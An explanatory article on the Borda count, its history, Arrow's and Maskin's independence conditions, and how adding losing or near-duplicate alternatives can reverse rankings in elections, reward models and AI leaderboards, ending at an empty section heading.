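# How added or strategically nominated alternatives change Borda-style rankings, in elections, reward models and AI leaderboards

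## How does the Borda count combine many rankings into one?

The Borda count is a voting rule in which voters rank the alternatives instead of picking one. On each ballot, an alternative earns one point for every alternative ranked below it, and the alternative with the most points overall wins. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval officer who proposed it to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770. An "alternative" can be anything people want to rank, such as a candidate for office, a chatbot's answer or the chatbot itself. A "voter" is anyone or anything that supplies a ranking, including a test that orders AI models by score.

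Critics have objected since the eighteenth century that the points an alternative earns under the Borda count depend on what else is on the list. A newcomer with no chance of winning can reverse the order of two others, even though no voter has changed their mind about those two. People who control the list may therefore control the result.

### Points for places

A profile is the full collection of the voters' rankings. The profile below has 21 voters and three alternatives. It comes from Borda's paper, which Barnett (2021) translates in part in *The French Connection*.

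| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A positional rule gives a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot and adds them up. The points form a score vector, (s₁, s₂, …, sₘ) for m alternatives, in which no place earns less than the place below it. Plurality, the familiar rule that counts only first choices, has the vector (1, 0, …, 0). Anti-plurality has (1, …, 1, 0), which amounts to electing whoever has the fewest last places. The Borda vector is (m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0), with equal steps all the way down. On Borda's 21 ballots the three rules give these totals:

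| Rule | Score vector | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, 0) | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Anti-plurality | (1, 1, 0) | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Borda | (2, 1, 0) | 16 | 21 | 26 |

A wins under plurality even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last, and the Borda count reverses the whole plurality order. Borda explained that those 13 voters had split their first places between B and C. He compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third.

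The totals in Borda's own paper are 37, 42 and 47 because he gave 3, 2 and 1 points. The ranking is the same, since adding the same number of points to every place, or multiplying all the points by the same positive number, doesn't change the order. Unequal gaps between places can change it. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) describes two scoring systems with unequal gaps. In Nauru, a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. Ballots for baseball's Most Valuable Player award give 14 points for first place, 9 for second, and one point less for each place after that. Both systems fall between Borda and plurality because they give extra weight to first place.

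### Three routes to the same order

A Borda score can also be computed from an alternative's average rank. With m alternatives, one in place r has m − r alternatives below it, so with n voters its average rank is m − Borda(x)/n, and the highest score always goes with the best (lowest) average rank. In Borda's example, C has an average rank of 1.76, B of 2.00 and A of 2.24. In *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting*, McLean and London (1992) describe the principle as electing the candidate who stands highest on average on the ballot papers.

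The third route goes through head-to-head contests, and it matters most for what follows. Write N(x, y) for the number of voters who rank x above y. Then

Borda(x) = Σ N(x, y), summed over every other alternative y.

The same 21 ballots give this table of pairwise votes, and its last column repeats the Borda scores.

| | Votes over A | Votes over B | Votes over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 16 |
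| B | 13 | – | 8 | 21 |
| C | 13 | 13 | – | 26 |

On each ballot, x earns one point for every alternative it beats, so its total is the same whether the points are added ballot by ballot or opponent by opponent. Borda proved this equivalence himself but recommended ranked ballots because holding a separate vote on every pair soon gets awkward, with ten alternatives requiring 45 votes.

The formula uses only the table of pairwise votes, so anyone with enough pairwise comparisons can compute a Borda score, even if no voter gave a full ranking. Each rival adds a term to the sum. B's score therefore includes B's votes over A, which bear directly on the choice between A and B, but also B's votes over C.

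### The Condorcet winner

Borda's contemporary and rival, the Marquis de Condorcet, worked from the same pairwise table and drew a different conclusion. An alternative that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote now bears the name Condorcet winner. Condorcet cared about who won each contest, whereas Borda's sum also registers by how much. In the example above they agree, since C beats both A and B by 13 to 8. They disagree on a profile of 81 voters that Condorcet devised, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reproduces:

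| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B wins the Borda count with 109 points, against 101 for A and 33 for C, because B's nine-vote advantage over A in the contests against C (69 to 60) outweighs its one-vote loss to A.

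No score vector puts A ahead of B unless a second place earns more than a first. Both have 11 last places, but B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 first places and 39 second places. The mathematician Peter Fishburn generalised the example in 1974, showing that with any number m ≥ 3 of alternatives, some profile has a Condorcet winner that scores below at least m − 2 of the others under every positional rule that gives fewer points for each lower place.

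A Condorcet winner can lose under Borda, but it cannot come last. It takes more than half the votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so its score is above the average of n(m − 1)/2. By the same argument, an alternative that loses every contest scores below the average and cannot come first. Plurality does not guarantee this, since A wins the plurality vote on Borda's 21 ballots despite losing every contest.

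### Why people choose it

The usual argument for the Borda count is that it counts every choice on every ballot in the same way. Plurality counts only first choices. Single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates and passes their ballots on, uses lower choices only for some voters. Fox and Bruyns report that the philosopher Michael Dummett called single transferable vote "quasi-chaotic" for that reason.

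The Borda count also favours alternatives that many voters find acceptable. Barnett sets an exercise with 26 voters: 14 rank the alternatives A, B, C, D; eight rank them B, D, C, A; and four rank them D, A, C, B. More than half the voters put A first, but B wins by 52 points to 50 because 22 voters rank B first or second and eight rank A last. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the reader values compromise over majority rule. Such results seem to be uncommon in practice. Fox and Bruyns applied five variants of the rule to 421 ranked elections held in the United States between 2004 and 2023, and found that a majority's first choice rarely lost under some variants and never lost under others.

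Another attraction of the Borda count is that moving up on a ballot never hurts a candidate. Instant-runoff voting, the most common ranked method in American elections, lacks this property. Mary Peltola won Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 under that method. Fox and Bruyns calculate that she would have lost if 6,000 voters who had listed only Sarah Palin had instead ranked Peltola above Palin. Palin would have been eliminated first, and Nick Begich would have beaten Peltola in the final round.

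Few people can carefully rank dozens of candidates, so a Borda count needs a rule for how many points unranked candidates receive. Dummett proposed dividing the unused points equally among them. With five candidates, a voter who ranks only three gives them 5, 4 and 3 points, and the other two get 1.5 each, so every ballot still awards 15 points in total.

### What singles out the Borda count

In 1974 the mathematician H. Peyton Young showed that four conditions together pick out the Borda count from all rules that choose winners from rankings. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) restates them and credits Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981) with the matching result for a complete collective ranking. In plain words:

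- **Neutrality:** the names of the alternatives make no difference.
- **Consistency:** if two separate groups of voters share some winners, those shared winners are exactly the winners when the groups vote together.
- **Faithfulness:** with only one voter, that voter's favourite wins.
- **Cancellation:** if every pair of alternatives is tied head to head, all the alternatives tie.

Plurality violates cancellation. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A. Every pair is tied at one vote each, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. Borda produces one by giving each alternative 2 points, while plurality gives A and C one vote each and B none. Bubboloni and Gori (2022) prove in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* that only three rules meet the other three conditions: the Borda count, the Borda count turned upside down, and the rule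 that always declares a tie among everyone. Faithfulness is needed only to exclude the last two, and requiring the rule to choose the voter's favorite in a single one-voter election is enough to do that.

The Borda count and Condorcet's approach differ on consistency, as the 81 ballots show. In an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Donald Saari divides the voters into three groups. The first has 30 voters, ten each for A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The second has three voters, one each for A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C. In both groups, each alternative appears in each position equally often, so a rule that treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally must declare a tie. The remaining 48 voters all rank C last and prefer B to A by 28 to 20, so by consistency B should win overall.

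Head-to-head majorities do not cancel in this way. The rotation of thirty gives A a lead of 20 to 10 over B, and A's one-vote majority among the 81 depends on that lead. Every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner breaks consistency on some profile. That is a reason to accept B for those who find consistency compelling, and to give up consistency for those who regard a head-to-head majority as decisive.

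Young's conditions all keep the list of alternatives fixed and vary the voters, their ballots or the names, so the theorem doesn't limit how the ranking can change when the list changes.

### From Cusanus to Condorcet

The German churchman Nicholas of Cusa, or Cusanus, described the rule before Borda, in *De concordantia catholica* (1433–34), as a way to elect the Holy Roman Emperor. In the translation that McLean and London print, each elector receives a slip for every candidate, withdraws, and marks a 1 on the slip of the least suitable, a 2 on the next, and so on up to the best. The electors throw the slips into an empty bag, a priest reads them out, and a teller adds up each candidate's numbers. Cusanus argued that the method takes account of every comparison between candidates. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2004), in *Die Wahlsysteme des Nicolaus Cusanus*, know of no earlier source for adding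 up ranks.

The Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull described elections by pairwise comparison earlier, in the 1280s. McLean and London read one of his procedures as a Borda count computed from pairwise comparisons. After another of Llull's texts came to light, McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, concluded that Llull meant to count the pairwise contests each candidate won, which is a different rule.

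Cusanus's proposal was forgotten, and Borda seems to have thought of the idea independently. His paper was not printed until 1784, when Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, published it because he wanted to rebut it. Using the 81 ballots, with the alternatives named Peter, Paul and Jack (A, B and C above), Condorcet objected that the points method mixes votes between Peter and Paul with votes that compare either of them to Jack. He wrote that a method that "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgement" is bound to lead to error. McLean dates the passage to 1788, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the 81-ballot example to Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785. The objection anticipates the condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous in 1951 as independence of irrelevant alternatives. When McLean showed Arrow a draft translation in 1990, Arrow was surprised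 that Condorcet had had the idea almost two centuries before him, but correctly pointed out that Condorcet had never formalised it.

The Institut de France, successor to the Academy, tried the rule for its elections from 1796 and dropped it in 1800. Members had learned to rank their favourites' strongest rivals last. Borda reportedly said his method was only for honest men.

The Borda count, or something close to it, has at least three uses today. Slovenia uses it to elect the two members of parliament who represent the country's Italian and Hungarian minorities, according to Fox and Bruyns. AI developers train reward models, which score an AI system's responses, on people's choices between pairs of responses. They often use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that ranks responses by their total wins when every pair is compared equally often. Some leaderboards order AI models by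 mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on a task, averaged over the tasks. Without ties, this gives the same order as a Borda count with the tasks as voters.

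## When is an alternative irrelevant, and should it be ignored?

Since Arrow formalised independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), writers have used the same name for other requirements, and a good reason to accept one may not support another.

### Three conditions with one name

Arrow's IIA holds the list of alternatives fixed and compares two profiles. If every voter orders x and y the same way in both profiles, the collective order of x and y must be the same in both, wherever the voters put everything else. The Borda count fails this condition in an example from the economist Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. With 100 voters it looks like this:

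| | C in the middle | C at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 45 voters | A, C, B | A, B, C |
| 55 voters | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Borda scores | A 145, B 110, C 45 | A 145, B 155, C 0 |

The only difference between the columns is that 45 voters have moved C from second place to last. No voter has changed how they rank A against B, yet the winner changes from A to B.

Menu independence requires that adding or removing an alternative leave the collective order of the others unchanged. The Borda count fails this as well. If C withdraws from the left-hand column and officials recount the ballots, B beats A by 55 to 45. The failure depends on the recount, because A would stay ahead if officials crossed out C and kept the old totals.

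For rules that use only the voters' rankings of the listed alternatives, menu independence implies Arrow's IIA, because the order of any two alternatives must always match the result of a vote on those two alone. But a rule can satisfy Arrow's IIA without menu independence. Suppose voters may cast only the ballots A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Anyone who prefers A to B has A exactly one place higher, and anyone who prefers B to A has B exactly two places higher. How each voter ranks A against B therefore determines the difference between the two Borda scores, so Arrow's IIA holds. If three voters choose A-B-C, three choose C-A-B and four choose B-C-A, B wins with 11 points, against 10 for C and 9 for A. If C withdraws, A beats B by six to four, so menu independence fails.

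The two conditions therefore lead to different results about when the Borda count is well behaved. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) proves a theorem that ties Arrow's IIA to sets of ballots with a particular cyclic structure, which these three rotations have. It also considers a version of IIA named after John Nash, which requires a winner to still win after some of the losers drop out. The Borda count satisfies Nash's version only if no more than two alternatives can appear in first place, and the three rotations put three alternatives there.

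In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a condition on choice probabilities rather than collective rankings. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If people choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and a new option C takes half of all choices, A must fall to 30% and B to 20%. That is implausible when C is nearly a copy of B, since C would then draw mostly on people who liked B. The condition doesn't apply to the Borda count, which produces scores, but it is built into the Bradley–Terry model.

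### What Arrow proved

Arrow's theorem is about his own version of IIA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on a rule that combines the rankings of a finite number of voters, who may rank alternatives as equal:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
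- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x strictly above y.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's strict preferences prevail on every profile, whatever the others want.
- Arrow's IIA, as defined above.

Arrow proved that with more than two alternatives, no rule meets all five.

The Borda count meets the first four, so it must violate IIA for some sets of votes. Pairwise majority voting satisfies IIA, because it decides between x and y by looking only at how voters rank those two, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. If one voter ranks A-B-C, another B-C-A and a third C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any rule that always produces a ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator must sometimes let a third alternative affect how two others are ranked. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, or that all rules are equally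 susceptible.

Some restrictions on the ballots let majority voting avoid this problem. Preferences are single-peaked when the alternatives lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from that voter's favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always yields an ordering when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The Borda count can still fail IIA when preferences are single-peaked. It does so in the table above, where all the ballots are single-peaked on a line with the alternatives in the order B, A, C.

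Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to rules that use absolute scores, because it covers only functions of rankings, and two voters with the same ranking may give different grades. Suppose three voters grade A at 9, 4 and 6, and B at 7, 6 and 5. A leads by 19 to 18, and no grade given to C can change either total. This holds only if voters grade each alternative on its own. If they stretch their scale so that the best alternative on the list always gets a 10 and the worst a 0, adding an alternative can change the grades of the others.

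Arrow kept to rankings because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's strength of feeling to another's. Maskin makes the more practical objection that offering someone a choice between x and y reveals which they prefer, but no known experiment verifies how much they prefer it. Choices between lotteries come closest, but they measure attitudes to risk rather than strength of preference. Voters also have a reason to exaggerate their grades even when there are only two alternatives.

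### Reasons for accepting IIA

Arrow defended the condition briefly, using the example of a candidate who dies after the voting. He wrote that the choice among the survivors should not depend on preferences for the dead candidate. But in this example the voters' preferences stay the same while the list of candidates gets shorter, so it supports menu independence, which is a different condition. The philosopher Bengt Hansson concluded that Arrow had confused the two conditions, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others disagree.

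In 1963 Arrow added that a society can observe preferences only among alternatives available to it. That is a reason to disregard candidates who aren't running, but not those who are. The political theorist Gerry Mackie illustrated the difference with the US presidential election of 2000. Nobody thinks the choice between Al Gore and George W. Bush should have depended on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But Arrow's IIA also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and those opinions were as observable as any others. Mackie objects that "irrelevant" covers both cases when only Lincoln is irrelevant in the ordinary sense.

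Strategic voting gives a stronger reason to ignore irrelevant alternatives. At the Institut de France, for example, voters ranked strong rivals last. McLean argues that a voting method without IIA is open to gross manipulation of this kind. His argument is about how people will vote once they know the rule, and it does not settle whether C's position in sincere rankings is evidence about A and B.

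### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin thinks that independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is too strong, and that the usual argument for it supports only a weaker condition. IIA is usually defended as a way to prevent spoilers and vote-splitting. In an example loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third; 25% rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump third; and 35% rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third. Trump wins under plurality although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich. If the 25% moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win. No voter would have changed their ranking of Kasich relative to Trump, so a rule that satisfies IIA could not elect Trump in the first case and Kasich in the second.

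Maskin's next premise is that IIA forbids more than this. In the table above, nobody ranks C first in either column, so C takes no first places from B. Yet IIA forbids the switch from A to B, as it does the switch from Kasich to Trump.

The remaining premise is that C's position is evidence of how strongly voters feel about A versus B. When 45 voters put C between A and B, the gap between A and B is probably larger for them than when they put C below both. Maskin proves this from an assumption called exchangeability, which means that an outside observer who doesn't yet know what the alternatives are has no reason to expect any one of them to be better liked, or more similar to another, than the rest. Suppose a voter's three levels of satisfaction are 10, 6 and 0. The gap between A and B is 10 if C is between them, 4 if C is last and 6 if C is first. For any three different levels, the gap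 is largest when C is in between. Under exchangeability, every assignment of the levels to the alternatives is equally likely, so the expected gap is also largest in that case.

With three alternatives, the arithmetic even supports the Borda count's exact weights. The two smaller gaps always add up to the larger one, so their average is half of it, as 4 and 6 average half of 10. A two-place lead is therefore worth, on average, twice a one-place lead. With more alternatives, this ratio is not always exact. The average also combines gaps of different sizes that cannot be distinguished from the ballots. Maskin acknowledges that the observer cannot tell whether the gap is larger when C is above both or below both.

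He therefore proposes modified IIA, which requires the collective order of x and y to be the same in two profiles if every voter ranks them in the same order, with the same number of alternatives between them, in both. The Borda count satisfies this because a voter who ranks x above y with k alternatives in between always gives x exactly k + 1 more points than y. Plurality violates it in the primary example. When the 25% moved Rubio from first to last, he wasn't between Kasich and Trump before or after, so modified IIA still forbids the change of winner. Ordinary and instant runoffs fail for much the same reason.

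Maskin's claim that the weaker condition still rules out spoilers depends on how he defines a spoiler. Arrow's framework has a fixed list of candidates, so Maskin treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last. A spoiler is then a candidate who changes the order of two others when some voters move that candidate from the bottom of their ballots to the top. Under the Borda count, such a move never changes the order of the other two, because the gap between them on each ballot stays the same. But a losing candidate who enters in the middle of some ballots can change the winner. In the left-hand column, A wins with C on the list and B wins without C, so most people would call C a spoiler. Modified IIA therefore rules out vote-splitting but not the kind of interference to which the Borda count is prone.

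### From the weaker condition to the Borda count

Maskin's main theorem is that modified IIA, together with six other conditions, picks out the Borda count from all rules that turn strict individual rankings into a collective ranking. Two of them are familiar: unrestricted domain, and neutrality between alternatives. The others are:

- Anonymity: if voters exchange ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
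- Positive responsiveness: if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x cannot fall relative to y in the collective ranking, and if the two were tied, x moves ahead.
- Ranking consistency: if separate groups of voters all arrive at the same ranking without ties, the alternative at its top also comes top when the groups vote together.
- Continuity: if x is at least level with y on a series of profiles that come ever closer to some final profile, x is at least level with y on that one too.

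Maskin's ranking consistency is much weaker than the consistency condition in Young's theorem, which only positional rules can satisfy alongside anonymity and neutrality. Nearly all the rules in use satisfy ranking consistency, as do instant runoffs and many rules that always elect a Condorcet winner. Nearly all the rules in use also satisfy each of Maskin's other conditions except modified IIA, which is why he regards modified IIA as the condition that distinguishes the Borda count.

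A special case shows where the Borda weights come from. Suppose a third of the voters rank A-B-C, a third B-C-A and a third C-A-B. By anonymity and neutrality, all three alternatives must tie, as in Saari's groups of rotated ballots. A is one place above B on two of these ballots, A-B-C and C-A-B. Voters can switch between those two without affecting the tie between A and B, because under modified IIA the result depends only on how each voter orders A and B and how many alternatives they place in between. A and B therefore tie whenever two-thirds of voters put A one place higher and one-third put B two places higher. By positive responsiveness, A wins if the first group is larger than two-thirds and loses if it is smaller. The Borda count has the same threshold, which is why A lost to B in the ten-voter example with six supporters out of ten. Together, the conditions imply that one voter's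 two-place lead cancels two voters' one-place leads, although none of them involves comparing one voter's feelings with another's.

Maskin's proof treats the electorate as a continuum, so it measures each group of voters as a share of the whole rather than as a number of people. Maskin listed finite electorates among the open questions. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, has since settled the finite case for four or more alternatives, using fewer conditions than Maskin. Only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality: the Borda count, the reversed Borda count, and the rule that always ties all the alternatives. Of these, only the Borda count also satisfies the Pareto condition.

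For three alternatives, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules other than the Borda count that satisfy modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and Pareto. One of them, which Maskin prints, uses the shares of voters who put x two places above y (p), x one place above y (q), y one place above x (r) and y two places above x (s). The Borda count ranks x above y when (2p − r) + (q − 2s) is positive. Gendler's rule multiplies the first bracket by 6 + p + r and the second by 6 + q + s before adding them. With p = 30%, q = 13%, r = 40% and s = 17%, the Borda count puts y narrowly ahead and Gendler's rule puts x ahead. Gendler's rule violates ranking consistency, which is why Maskin needs that condition when there are three alternatives.

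For longer lists, then, someone who accepts modified IIA and equal treatment of voters and alternatives has very nearly accepted the Borda count. The case for Borda therefore depends mostly on whether the number of alternatives between x and y should matter.

### Do gaps between ranks measure intensity?

The number of alternatives a voter ranks between two others indicates how strongly the voter prefers one to the other only if the alternatives on the list are spread out in a meaningful way. Suppose a committee is choosing between a budget of 10 million and one of 20 million. If someone adds the nine budgets from 11 to 19 million, many members will rank all nine between the original two. The Borda count then gives those members' preferences between the original two ten times as much weight as before, even though no one cares more about the budget.

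When C is a slightly worse copy of A, the number of ranks between A and B does not indicate how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. Voters who prefer A to B will rank A-C-B, and voters who prefer B to A will rank B-A-C. C falls between A and B exactly when the voter prefers A, so its position adds no information beyond the order of A and B. The Borda count nevertheless doubles the weight of every vote for A over B.

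Maskin's exchangeability assumption is a partial reply. He defends it by supposing that a society adopts its voting rule long before it knows what the alternatives will be. Some future lists will contain copies, but nobody can say in advance which alternative will be copied, so the assumption can still hold on average over all future uses. This is a fair argument for adopting the Borda count when nothing is known about the alternatives, but a poor one for trusting the result once the list is known and C is plainly a copy of A. It also doesn't account for the people who write the list, who will know the rule and may choose alternatives accordingly.

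Dummett (1998), in *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, reached a similar diagnosis from the standard objection to the rule, that somebody can help y to win by introducing a z that every voter ranks immediately below y. He was not very worried that people would do this on purpose, but he thought it exposed a defect: treating every step down the ballot as equal "imposes a penalty for dissimilarity". A distinctive alternative has no similar one to give it the extra step that y gets from z. Dummett proposed varying the size of the steps with how dissimilar voters find the alternatives, as judged from their rankings. He described two ways of doing this, which often but not always cancel the effect of the added alternative, and he questioned whether cancelling it altogether would be desirable.

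One reason for that hesitation is that a third alternative can be informative even if rankings are not taken to show how strongly voters feel. Suppose five voters rank A-B-C, three rank B-C-A and two rank C-B-A. A and B tie at five votes each, but B beats C by eight to two while A only ties with C. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, argues that this indirect comparison should break the tie in favour of B, and that it is not mysterious for a choice to change when an alternative brings new information.

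Nehring worries about added alternatives that bring no new information. He considers two projects, a and b, of which most people prefer b, and then adds several slightly inferior variants of a. If the variants are evidently inferior (a with a few pennies thrown away, for instance), anyone could have predicted the new ballots from the old ones, and he sees no argument at all for switching to a. If the alternatives are only labels and nobody knows how they are related, a's better results than b against every variant might be a slight reason to think better of a. In both situations, the Borda count picks a once there are enough variants, however large the majority for b. If one voter in ten prefers a, nine variants are enough.

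Nehring proposes to keep the Borda count's structure but drop its equal weights. Each alternative e gets a weight w(e), and the strength of a voter's preference for x over y is half of w(x), plus half of w(y), plus the weights of everything the voter ranks between them. Equal weights give the ordinary Borda count. Nehring suggests weights proportional to first places, though he doesn't claim they are ideal. In Maskin's table, C has no first places in either column, so it gets no weight. This discards the evidence Maskin wants to use, and B wins both times by 55 to 45.

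Each of them could be right about that table. In its left-hand column, all 100 voters rank C immediately below A. C may be a genuine alternative that 45 people find much better than B, so that its position is some evidence of how much they dislike B. Or C may be a copy of A that one of A's supporters put on the list, which is the manoeuvre in Dummett's standard objection. The ballots are identical in the two cases, so any rule that uses only rankings must give the same answer in both.

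## Why can adding a losing alternative change the Borda winner?

A Borda score adds up an alternative's votes against every rival, so each new rival adds a term to everyone's sum. Suppose z joins a list that already contains A and B, and no voter reorders the alternatives that were there before. A's score rises by N(A, z), the number of voters who rank A above z, and B's rises by N(B, z). The lead of A over B, meaning A's score minus B's, therefore changes by

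N(A, z) − N(B, z).

The lead stays the same only if A and B get equally many votes against z. Otherwise adding z helps whichever of them gets more. The formula doesn't include z's own score, so z can come last and still change the winner.

When z is added, a voter who ranks it below both A and B gives each of them an extra point, and a voter who ranks it above both gives neither one. Only voters who rank z between A and B change the lead, each by one point towards the one they prefer. On Condorcet's 81 ballots, where adding C puts B ahead of A, only 11 voters change the lead. Ten rank B-C-A and one ranks A-C-B, so together they move it nine points towards B.

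Adding one alternative z can improve B's score relative to A's by at most N(B, A) points, because only the N(B, A) voters who prefer B to A can rank z below B and above A. If every voter prefers A to B, no number of additions will put B ahead of A.

### A five-voter example

Three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins 3 to 2. Then C is added, and every voter ranks it immediately below B.

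| Voters | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A | B, C, A |
| Borda scores | A 3, B 2 | A 6, B 7, C 2 |

Adding C gives A and B one point each on the first three ballots. On each of the other two, only B gains a point, which turns B's one-point deficit into a one-point lead.

C is very weak. No voter ranks it first, all five prefer B to it, and it loses to A by 3 to 2. A still has a majority of first places, so it still beats both B and C head to head.

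Brams and Fishburn (2002) use the same five ballots to show how voters might respond. If A's three supporters insincerely rank C above B, the scores become A 6, C 5 and B 4. C is now between A and B on every ballot, and three of the five rank A first. The majority can therefore elect its first choice, but only by misreporting its preference between B and C.

### How many additions does a minority need?

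Overcoming a larger majority takes more added alternatives. Suppose a share p of the voters, more than half, prefers A to B, and every voter ranks k new alternatives immediately below B. The majority then ranks A, then B, then the new alternatives, while the minority ranks B, then the new alternatives, then A.

Before the newcomers join, A's lead per voter is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Each newcomer reduces it by 1 − p, because only the minority puts the newcomer between B and A. B therefore wins when k(1 − p) is greater than 2p − 1, which means

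k > (2p − 1)/(1 − p).

With 100 voters, the formula gives these results:

| Share preferring A to B | (2p − 1)/(1 − p) | Additions needed | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 1 | 120 | 140 |
| 75% | 2 | 3 | 300 | 325 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 900 | 910 |

Two additions would only produce a tie in the second row, as would eight in the third. The right-hand side of the formula also equals 1/(1 − p) − 2, so if one voter in N prefers B, N − 1 additions are enough. One voter in ten needs nine, the figure in Nehring's example of slightly inferior variants, and one voter in a hundred needs 99. No other placement of the added alternatives could put B ahead with fewer, because each one already shifts the lead by N(B, A), the most it can.

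The newcomers help B only if they are worse than B. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer A to B, and the newcomer is so similar to B that the same 60 prefer A to it, while voters split evenly between B and the newcomer. A then gets 60 votes against the newcomer and B gets 50, so A's lead grows by ten points. The newcomer would help B if every voter found it slightly worse than B.

### Reversing a whole ranking

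An added alternative can also reverse the order of all the others. Brams and Fishburn give this example with seven voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | B | A | X |
| 2 | B | A | X | C |
| 2 | A | X | C | B |

Every voter ranks X immediately below A. If X leaves the list and everyone else moves up, the Borda order is C, B, A. With X on the list it is A, B, C. The votes over X account for the whole difference:

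| | Score without X | Votes over X | Score with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| X | – | – | 6 |

The right order is harder to identify here than in the five-voter example, where A had a clear majority. Head to head, C beats B by 5 to 2, B beats A by 5 to 2, and A beats C by 4 to 3, so the majority preferences form a cycle. X also beats C by 4 to 3, despite coming last overall. A defender of the longer list can argue that C should not win if most voters prefer X to it and everyone prefers A to X. Someone who prefers the shorter list can reply that X is plainly an inferior version of A, so asking voters about X only counts their opinion of A again.

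The origin of these seven ballots is unclear. Brams and Fishburn name no source for them, and credit the general phenomenon to several papers, starting with one by Roger Davidson and Robert Odeh in 1972. Another of those papers, Fishburn's *Paradoxes of Voting* (1974), examines cases in which the winner becomes a loser after some of the losers drop out. This is evidence that Fishburn did early work on such reversals, but not that he devised these seven ballots.

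Fishburn gave a more extreme construction in a second 1974 paper. For any number of alternatives, three or more, some profile has a Borda winner that comes last on every shorter list that includes it, except one list of two. The exception is unavoidable because a Borda winner can't lose every head-to-head contest. The simplest case is B in the five-voter example, which wins on the full list but loses to A head-to-head and beats only C.

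### What can happen when the list changes?

Fishburn showed in 1981 that such reversals are possible under any positional rule that gives each place more points than the one below it. For any list of three or more alternatives, there is a profile on which removing either the top or the bottom alternative reverses the order of all the rest. The following year Donald Saari proved a broader result, which allows one positional rule for the full list and another for the shorter one. As long as neither rule gives every place the same number of points, then for any order of the full list, any alternative removed, and any order of those that remain, some profile produces both orders.

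The Borda count offers no more protection than plurality when a single alternative is removed. The two methods differ when several shorter lists are compared at once. A list of m alternatives contains 2ᵐ − (m + 1) lists of two or more, counting the full one, which is four lists for three alternatives and 1,013 for ten. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Voting paradoxes* describes Saari's theorem that, for almost any choice of points for each list, one can pick any ranking for each list and some profile will produce them all, even if the rankings contradict one another.

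The Borda count is an exception, because its scores on every list come from the same table of pairwise votes. Suppose four voters rank B-A-C, four rank C-A-B and three rank A-B-C. A is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by 7 to 4, but it comes last under plurality, with three first places against four each for B and C. Under the Borda count, A wins with 14 points, against 11 for B and 8 for C, and the Borda count never ranks a Condorcet winner last. Saari later proved that every other choice of positional rules allows all the combinations of rankings across the shorter lists that the Borda count allows, plus some that it rules out.

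Borda also does best among positional rules in a calculation that Brams and Fishburn report. If a very large number of voters each pick a ranking at random and a randomly chosen loser then drops out, the original winner is most likely to win again when both counts use Borda points. Fishburn's 1974 simulations, which also used random ballots, suggested that the most extreme reversals are exceedingly unlikely in practice. But random ballots don't contain families of similar alternatives, so those probabilities are a poor guide to a list with one A and nine slightly worse versions of B.

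### The difference from vote splitting

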